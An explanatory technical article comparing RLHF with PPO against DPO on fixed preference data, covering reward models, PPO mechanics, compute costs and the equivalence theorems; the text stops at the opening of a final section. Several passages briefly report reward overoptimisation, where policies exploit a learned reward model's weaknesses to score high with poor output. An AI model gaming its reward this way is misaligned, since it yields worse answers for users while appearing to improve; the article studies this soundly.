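# RLHF with PPO on fixed preference data: when the full pipeline is unnecessary, and what a wrong reward model does to it

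## How does RLHF with PPO work, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and then to respond to requests through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers that people wrote. RLHF adds two stages. In the first, developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. In the second, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

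In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called the policy. For a language model, this is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, serves as the reference policy, and the trained policy should not move too far from it.

The second stage accounts for most of the expense and engineering. Since 2023, developers have been able to skip it by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. To judge what the full pipeline offers over DPO, a team that will collect no more comparisons needs to know how the pipeline works and what a run costs.

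The pipeline grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and used it to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The researchers used A2C and TRPO rather than PPO, and kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used PPO to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in large batches. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model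 ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general instruction-following with InstructGPT, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present InstructGPT's sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO as the standard form.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

The running example is a prompt that the survey by Liu and colleagues takes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording this preference make up one preference pair.

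The label is a single bit, so it doesn't record whether the rater chose the second answer because it was correct, because it was longer, or because the advice at the end seemed careful.

Turning such labels into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

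$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. If the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model predicts that about 82% of choices will favor the Ramaphosa answer. Equal scores give 50%.

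The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the supervised fine-tuned model by adding a new output layer that returns one number, and training fits that network, with parameters φ, by minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made. With the scores above, the South Africa pair contributes a loss of 0.20. Had the network scored the two answers the other way round, the loss would be 1.70 and the correction to the weights correspondingly larger. This is ordinary supervised learning, close to logistic regression, and by the standards of the pipeline it is cheap and well behaved.

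The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater almost never picks the worse answer when the score gap is wide, but real raters sometimes do because they misread or misclick. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random. The standard loss does not include this correction.

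### The objective, and what stays fixed

Developers then freeze the reward model and turn to the policy. Simply maximising the average score would be risky, because the reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of answers, and a policy with no constraint can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore charges the policy for its distance from the reference policy:

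$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single sampled response, it reduces to $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the log of how many times more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

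*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the summarisation pipeline, sets β to 0.05. At that setting, one extra point of reward is enough to offset the penalty for a log-ratio of 20, which means a response nearly 500 million times more probable than before training. Spread evenly over a summary of thirty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), that increase makes each token a little less than twice as probable.

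Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

A preference dataset is static if nobody adds human labels once training starts. PPO on such a dataset still generates new responses throughout training, and the frozen reward model scores them. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model on 92,858 labelled pairs, then ran PPO for a million episodes, each a freshly sampled summary. That is more than ten new summaries for every human comparison, and no person judged any of them during training.

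The human judgments stay fixed while the policy's outputs keep changing. Earlier designs collected new judgments as the policy changed. Christiano and colleagues kept asking people about the agent's latest behaviour, and reported that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues describe a cycle in which samples from the improved policy go back to raters. A static dataset doesn't allow this correction, so training relies more on the KL penalty to limit such exploitation.

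### One PPO step

PPO repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. Each step begins with a batch of prompts. Huang and colleagues used 512 prompts per batch, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two methods on the same preference data, used 64 by default.

**Sampling.** The policy writes a response to each prompt one token at a time, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. For the South Africa prompt it might produce "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president", which appears in neither of the answers the rater compared. The training program also records the probability each token had when it was sampled, which the last part of the step uses.

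**Scoring.** The reward model takes the prompt and the finished response and returns a single score at the end-of-text marker. A response cut off at the length limit has no such marker, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give these responses a fixed score of −1, and Ivison and colleagues use a larger penalty, such as −10. Penalizing them also teaches the policy to finish its responses.

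**The KL penalty.** The reference policy processes the same text and supplies its own probability for each token. The program combines the two sources into a reward for every token $t$ of a response of length $T$:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; r_\phi(x,y)$$

Each token receives a small KL penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole completion. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the final token has a score of 4.50, and the other tokens have only KL penalties.

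**Advantages.** A single number at the end does not show which tokens earned it. A fourth network, the value network, addresses this by predicting, at each position, the total reward still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.5 after the prompt alone and 1.9 once the word "Cyril" has appeared, and the finished answer scores 2.0. The jump from 0.5 to 1.9 suggests that "Cyril" did nearly all the good, and the rest of the sentence hardly any. PPO formalises this as the advantage, how much better things went from a given token onward than the value network had predicted. The usual estimator is generalized advantage estimation:

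$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

$V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and γ, which discounts later rewards, is normally 1 for language models. When λ is 1, the sum reduces to the actual reward from token $t$ onward minus $V_t$, and when λ is 0, it uses only the change in prediction from one token to the next. Lowering λ makes the estimates less noisy but more dependent on the value network's accuracy. Huang et al. and Ivison et al. both chose 0.95. Most implementations then rescale the advantages across the batch to mean zero and unit variance.

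**The clipped update.** The program now raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, within limits. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it sampled the batch, and ε is typically 0.2. If "Cyril" had a probability of 0.30 at sampling time and a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising it as far as 0.36, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond that the clipped term is the smaller one and stays flat, so this token gives no reason to go further. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose. When an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply, and the gradient can still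 pull it back. The limit exists because the advantages describe the old policy's samples, and they become less informative as the new policy moves away from it.

The reference policy stays fixed throughout training, while $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is replaced at every step. The clip therefore limits how far the policy can move in each step, and the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference policy over the whole run. The two policies are easy to confuse, and an appendix by Ivison and colleagues prints the reference policy in the denominator of PPO's probability ratio, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ belongs.

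The same update also trains the value network to predict the rewards received, by minimising its squared error. The slightly changed policy then samples the next batch.

The roles of the four networks are as follows. Systems papers call the policy the actor and the value network the critic.

| Network | State during PPO | Starts as | Job in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | the supervised fine-tuned model | writes the responses and receives the clipped update |
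| Reference policy | frozen | a copy of the same model | supplies token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | frozen | the same model with a scoring layer, fitted to the preference pairs | gives each finished response one score |
| Value network | trained | usually a copy of the reward model | predicts the reward still to come at every token |

Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters, because early updates to a shared network partly destroyed what the policy had learned. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training systems for reasoning models, notes that the policy and value network can still share one body to save memory. It counts six separate model runs in one PPO step: one to generate, three to assess (by the reward model, reference policy and value network) and two to train.

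### Memory and computation

DPO keeps two of the four networks, the policy and the reference policy, and two of the six runs. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that a network in training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including weights, gradients and optimizer state, and that a frozen network takes 2. If all the networks are the same size, PPO needs 36 bytes per policy parameter and DPO needs 18. For a model of 7 billion parameters, that is 252 gigabytes for PPO and 126 for DPO, not counting working memory for the text. Huang and colleagues trained on machines with eight H100 GPUs, but for PPO at 6.9 billion parameters they still moved the reference policy and the reward model to CPU memory.

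Arithmetic can be counted the same way. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a pass that also updates the weights takes about six. A DPO step therefore takes about eight operations per parameter per token, six for the policy and two for the reference policy. A full PPO step takes about twenty, twelve to update two networks and eight for forward passes through all four. PPO therefore needs about two and a half times as much computation for each token it trains on, plus the computation to generate those tokens.

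### Generation time

Generating responses is slow because the model needs each token before it can compute the next, so the time grows with length no matter how many processors are available. When scoring a response, the network can process all positions at once because the whole text already exists. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies the sequential dependence in generation as the main bottleneck in online training.

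GPUs are also partly idle during generation. Generating a token requires moving a lot of data for little arithmetic, and *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up PPO, reports utilisation below 40% on three types of GPU. Uneven response lengths lower utilisation further, because a batch isn't finished until its longest response is. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the median response in a million real conversations had 378 tokens and the 95th percentile 1,373. They also compared two generation workers mid-run, and found that one with 24 responses in progress produced 1,453 tokens a second, while one with a single long response left produced 103.

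Published estimates of generation's share of the total differ widely. Ivison and colleagues put it above 95% of PPO training time, Wang and colleagues above 68%. The most detailed breakdown comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight A100 GPUs. Their median step, covering 1,024 responses, took 582 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
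|---|---|
| Generating responses | 181 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the value network | 151 |
| Recomputing the sampled tokens' probabilities | 43 |
| Running the value network forward | 38 |
| Advantages and synchronising weights | 6 |

Generation accounts for 31% of the total in these runs, and the two parts of the value network together account for slightly more. The runs used an automatic answer checker instead of a reward model and had no KL penalty, so a run on human preferences would add two more forward passes to every step. Many recent methods drop the value network, partly because of the compute it uses.

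The gap between 31% and 95% probably comes more from batching than from anything inherent in PPO. Ivison and colleagues generated 64 responses at a time. When they raised that to 512, total training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but their average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. They judged the drop too large and went back to 64.

### PPO and DPO side by side

Direct comparisons of training time and compute are scarce, and the best primary figures again come from Ivison and colleagues. With 13-billion-parameter models and about 60,000 preference pairs, PPO took three days on 256 TPU chips, apparently including about ten hours for the reward model. DPO took nine hours for three passes over the data. PPO therefore took eight times as long. It may have used sixteen times as many chip-hours, because the experiments ran on either 256 or 128 chips and the paper doesn't say which number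 DPO used. Ivison and colleagues also caution that they did not set out to compare the time or compute each method needs.

The paper's own batching experiment considerably reduces the gap in training time between PPO and DPO, with a small drop in performance. PPO takes 12 hours and the reward model takes ten, for a total of 22 hours, about two and a half times as long as the DPO run.

*TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports a smaller gap, with PPO needing 67 GPU-hours and plain DPO 48 to reach the same win rate on a dialogue dataset. Comparing the compute needed to reach equal quality is the right approach, but these numbers deserve little weight. The paper's carbon emissions figures are about twice what those hours imply for both methods, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

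*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took four hours and twenty minutes on four A100s. A team can repeat a run of that size with different settings far more often than a three-day run on 256 chips.

### Settings, details and failed runs

The number of attempts matters because PPO has more settings to get wrong than DPO. Huang and colleagues list five settings for DPO and fourteen for PPO, including λ, two clipping ranges, the weight of the value loss and the number of updates per batch. PPO also needs a reward model, which has its own settings.

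The same authors document more than twenty implementation choices that papers often leave out. Two of these can cause problems without producing an error message. The first is whether to use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability on each pass, so $\rho_t$ differs from 1 before any learning has happened and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The second is which token to use as filler when padding short texts to equal length. Many programs reuse the end marker and then ignore filler in the loss, so the model never learns to stop.

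Experienced groups do not agree on the right choices either. Ivison and colleagues compared five PPO implementations, including their own, on eight such details and found that all five matched on only one, the rescaling of advantages. However, Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and model size, without a search, and their larger models did well. PPO is much easier to reproduce than its reputation suggests once someone has documented the details.

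Runs can still fail, either because the policy overoptimises the reward or because the optimisation itself is unstable. Overoptimisation occurred in two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, which drifted very far from the reference policy and earned high reward, while a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Ivison and colleagues saw training collapse in some runs that made more than one pass over the prompts, and found that reusing a batch for several rounds of updates destabilised training. Training also became severely unstable when they computed token probabilities and value predictions once for a large batch, because these were slightly out of date by the later updates and the value network could not keep up.

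Li and colleagues had the same problem with long mathematical reasoning. With between 2 and 16 updates per batch, the randomness of the policy's output either collapsed towards zero or kept drifting upward. They blame the size and noisiness of the updates rather than the value network. When they took a single gradient step on each full batch instead, training stayed stable for hundreds of steps. Huang and colleagues had made four passes over each batch, generally without trouble, but their summaries were at most 53 tokens long, while the other two groups allowed responses of about 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Length may well explain the difference, though nobody has tested it across these setups.

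When PPO takes only one step per batch, the policy being updated is still the one that sampled the batch, so $\rho_t$ equals 1 for every token and the clip never takes effect. Both Li and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues, in their default setting, trained this way. Their PPO was in effect a plain policy gradient, which raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to its advantage. They used a value network as large as the policy to estimate that advantage.

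## Why can fixed preference data make the reinforcement learning stage redundant?

PPO approaches the best policy through hundreds or thousands of small updates on sampled text, but the objective it optimizes has an exact solution that can be written in one line. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used that solution to rewrite the reward model's loss so that it trains the policy itself. If the rewritten loss has the same optimum as the two-stage pipeline, then supervised learning on a fixed set of labels can reach that optimum without reinforcement learning.

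### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. With the KL penalty written out as an average over the policy's own responses, the RLHF objective for that prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over β, then rescaling so that the results sum to one:

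$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is the partition function. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$, solving for $r$ and substituting the result into $J$ makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

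The policy affects the KL term but not $Z(x)$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to work that predates DPO.

A case with three possible responses and β = 1 shows the formula at work:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
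|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to 2.793, which is $Z$, and dividing by it gives the optimal probabilities. The best policy still produces A, the worst response, 18% of the time, because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Its value under the objective is log 2.793, or 1.027, compared with 0.7 for the untrained reference policy. Always answering C earns a reward of 2 but incurs a KL penalty of 1.609, which leaves 0.391, less than the reference policy gets. A smaller β weakens the penalty, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy answers C more than 99.99% of the time.

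Applying the formula directly to a language model is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The reproduction by Huang and colleagues limits summaries to 53 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ texts of that length. The formula also gives the relative probability of a finished response, while a language model has to choose the next token. PPO avoids both problems by adjusting a network that can already generate text.

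### Reading the formula backwards

Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing $Z(x)$ by using the same equation in the other direction. Instead of starting from a reward and looking for its best policy, they start from a policy and ask which reward it would be best for:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it has the same value for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so when both responses answer the same prompt, the constant drops out:

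$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The last column of the table confirms this. The log-ratios rise by exactly 1 from A to B and again from B to C, as the rewards do. Each log-ratio is 1.027 lower than the original reward, but comparing responses cannot reveal a shift they all share. Bradley–Terry predicts that people will choose C over A 88% of the time, whether it is calculated from the rewards or from the log-ratios.

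Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that using only rewards of this form loses no generality. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each family of such functions contains exactly one implicit reward, the one where $Z(x)$ equals 1.

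The cancellation of this constant also explains why DPO needs no value network. In PPO, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, but it can make the gradient much noisier unless the value network supplies a baseline that offsets it. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the log of the partition function as this kind of baseline. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels and doesn't need to be estimated.

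### The DPO loss

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits it to the labels, just as the reward model was fitted:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

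This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, points out that people often think DPO skips reward learning, when it learns a reward model throughout. The loss for each pair uses four log-probabilities, those of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy. The responses never change, so a program can compute the reference values once, before training, and then remove the reference network from memory.

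For the question about South Africa's president, training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and training raises the log-probability of the Ramaphosa answer by 5 and lowers that of the Zuma answer by 10. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −1.0, and the gap of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. A separate reward model that scored the answers 2.0 and 0.5 would have the same loss.

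The gradient shows what each pair does to the policy. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference on the right pushes the preferred response up and the other down. The sigmoid in front is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.18 once the gap has reached 1.5, and 0.82 if the policy has the pair the wrong way round by the same amount. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly therefore have less and less effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate. (The paper's appendix swaps the two responses while deriving the gradient, but the version in its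 main text is right.)

The method also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings, also depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels again.

### Sampling adds no human judgement

A more general argument against the reinforcement learning stage needs none of DPO's algebra. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, take it from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. In two-stage RLHF, people's preferences produce the labels, the labels produce the reward model $\hat r$, and the reward model produces the policy $\hat\pi$. For any chain of this kind,

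$$I(\text{preferences};\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\, \hat r) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\, \text{labels})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can discard information about what people prefer, but it cannot create any.

The summarisation labels that Huang and colleagues used contain at most about 12 kilobytes of information, at one bit per label. PPO then generated a million summaries, but these added no human judgement, because the reward model scored each one by extrapolating from answers that people had compared.

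The reward model also inherits knowledge from the language model it started as. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, notes that everything in the reward model came from either the preference data or the shared base model, and offline methods have access to both. Generating text also doesn't bring in observations from outside, as it would for a robot trying out movements. With unlimited computing power, one could calculate the best policy for a reward model without drawing any samples.

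The argument therefore depends on both methods starting with the same base model and data. A reward model built on a stronger base model, or trained on additional comparisons, contributes information that a DPO run on the original pairs lacks. Additional prompts also contribute information, though less. Rafailov and colleagues mention that their PPO runs on summarisation used unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. These posts contain no preferences, but they give the policy more examples of the kind of text it will have to summarise.

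The inequality also limits only the amount of information available, not the computation needed to extract it. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can still take years. Similarly, a set of labels may determine a good policy that one training method finds far more easily than another.

### The equivalence theorems

Swamy and colleagues formalize the intuition in two theorems. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the language model can represent, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions the reward model can represent. Any policy can also serve as a reward function that scores a response by its log-probability under the policy, summed over all tokens. The set of reward functions obtained this way is $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$.

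The simpler theorem, numbered 2.2, leaves out the reference policy and sets β to 1. In place of the KL penalty, the objective has a bonus for entropy $H(\pi)$, which is larger the more varied the policy's responses are. The reward model $\hat r$ is the member of $\mathcal{R}$ with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss on the labels. Fitting a policy in the same way, with its log-probabilities as the scores, gives

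$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{mle}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_i \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big)$$

If $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, then

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{mle}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) = \hat\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}$$

In words, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the labels.

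The proof treats each stage of training as a projection, a search within some set for the member closest to a target. Distance is measured by KL divergence, which is not symmetric, so the direction matters. Forward KL averages over the data. For preference labels, it compares people's choices with the model's predictions, and minimising it is the same as maximising likelihood. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses and is large when the policy often produces responses that are improbable under the target. Maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, by the same algebra that gave the formula for $\pi^*$.

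The three-response example shows how much the direction of the KL divergence can matter. A policy that never answers C and splits its responses between A and B in the optimal proportions, 0.38 and 0.62, has a reverse KL to the optimum of only 0.75, because A and B are both reasonably probable under the optimum. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives zero probability to C, which the optimum answers more than half the time.

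DPO projects once, from the labels onto the set of policies by forward KL. RLHF first projects from the labels onto the set of reward functions by forward KL, then from the resulting reward function onto the set of policies by reverse KL. When $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ are the same set, the two forward projections solve the same problem, so $\hat r$ is $\log \hat\pi_{\mathrm{mle}}$. Exponentiating it gives $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{mle}}$, which belongs to $\Pi$. The reverse projection therefore returns this policy at distance zero, and the reinforcement learning stage uses all its sampling to recover the policy that DPO gets directly from the labels.

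Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy. Let $\pi^*_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ be the policy that minimises the DPO loss among all conceivable policies, including those that no network of the given size could represent, and let $\pi^*_{\mathrm{mle}}$ be the corresponding policy without the reference terms. If $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ and both of these policies belong to $\Pi$, then

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{dpo}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \hat\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}$$

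The additional condition is necessary because DPO scores a response by $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the set of scores a limited network can express in that form may differ from the set it can express as $\log\pi$. If the network can represent both unrestricted optima, this difference doesn't matter. The DPO optimum is then proportional to $\pi^*_{\mathrm{mle}}$ times $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is again the closed-form solution. Both versions of the printed proof omit the rescaling constant at this step, which is harmless because the constant depends only on the prompt. The later version also proves the result for sets of optima instead of assuming a single optimum.

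### What the assumptions mean for a real model

**Matching reward and policy classes.** The reward model and the policy usually differ only in their output layers, but that does not guarantee that they can represent the same reward functions. A reward model scores a finished response directly. A policy has to score it by summing token log-probabilities, each of which must account for how good the possible continuations are. To make the answer "Jacob Zuma" improbable, the policy has to lower the probability of "Jacob" as the first word or of "Zuma" as the second. The reward functions need to match only up to a constant for each prompt, since that constant affects neither the labels nor the optimal policy. If the reward model is much larger or smaller than the policy, there is little reason to expect a match.

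The theorems assume exact optimisation. They compare the best possible reward model, the best possible policy for that reward model, and the best possible direct fit. Real training stops after a few passes over the data, and as Liu and colleagues note, PPO solves its objective only approximately. Rafailov and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment with film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. PPO trained on that true reward still earned less than DPO at the same distance from the reference policy, so it had not found the exact optimum, which no method can beat.

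The optimal policy must be realizable, meaning that the network can represent the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward for all prompts at once. The original DPO derivation makes the same assumption when it optimises over every possible policy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper that derives alignment objectives from statistical assumptions, calls this "all-policy" assumption unrealistic. If the network can't represent the target, forward and reverse projection generally give different approximations to it, so DPO and PPO can produce different policies even with unlimited labels.

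**Bradley–Terry preferences.** The two methods don't need this assumption to agree with each other, because both fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. But if people do not choose that way, both methods can give the same wrong answer. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so both DPO and an ideal PPO run leave the reference policy unchanged. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley–Terry is not a reasonable assumption for labels pooled from many raters, which is how large datasets are built.

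The requirement that the reference policy give every response some probability is less of a problem. A language model meets it because its output layer gives every token a probability above zero, although some of these probabilities are far too small to matter in practice.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods share an objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy also gives the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. This condition may well fail. If β is 4 in the three-response example, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. People would choose C over A 88% of the time, but the policy still answers A more often because the heavy KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy, which favors A.

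DPO and RLHF share this weakness of the objective. With plentiful labels, DPO's loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in reward, which is 2 for C and A. At β = 4, the policy that satisfies this is again 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as maximising its advantage over the reference policy, which would keep widening the gap between C and A. Under Bradley–Terry, however, 12% of the comparisons between C and A favour A, and those labels stop the gap at 2. Yang and colleagues' condition identifies when the optimum agrees with people's preferences, but DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds.

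### The same optimum, but not the same result

The theorems show that two ideal procedures end at the same set of best policies, but two training runs on a few tens of thousands of labels may not perform equally well. The three-response example can illustrate why.

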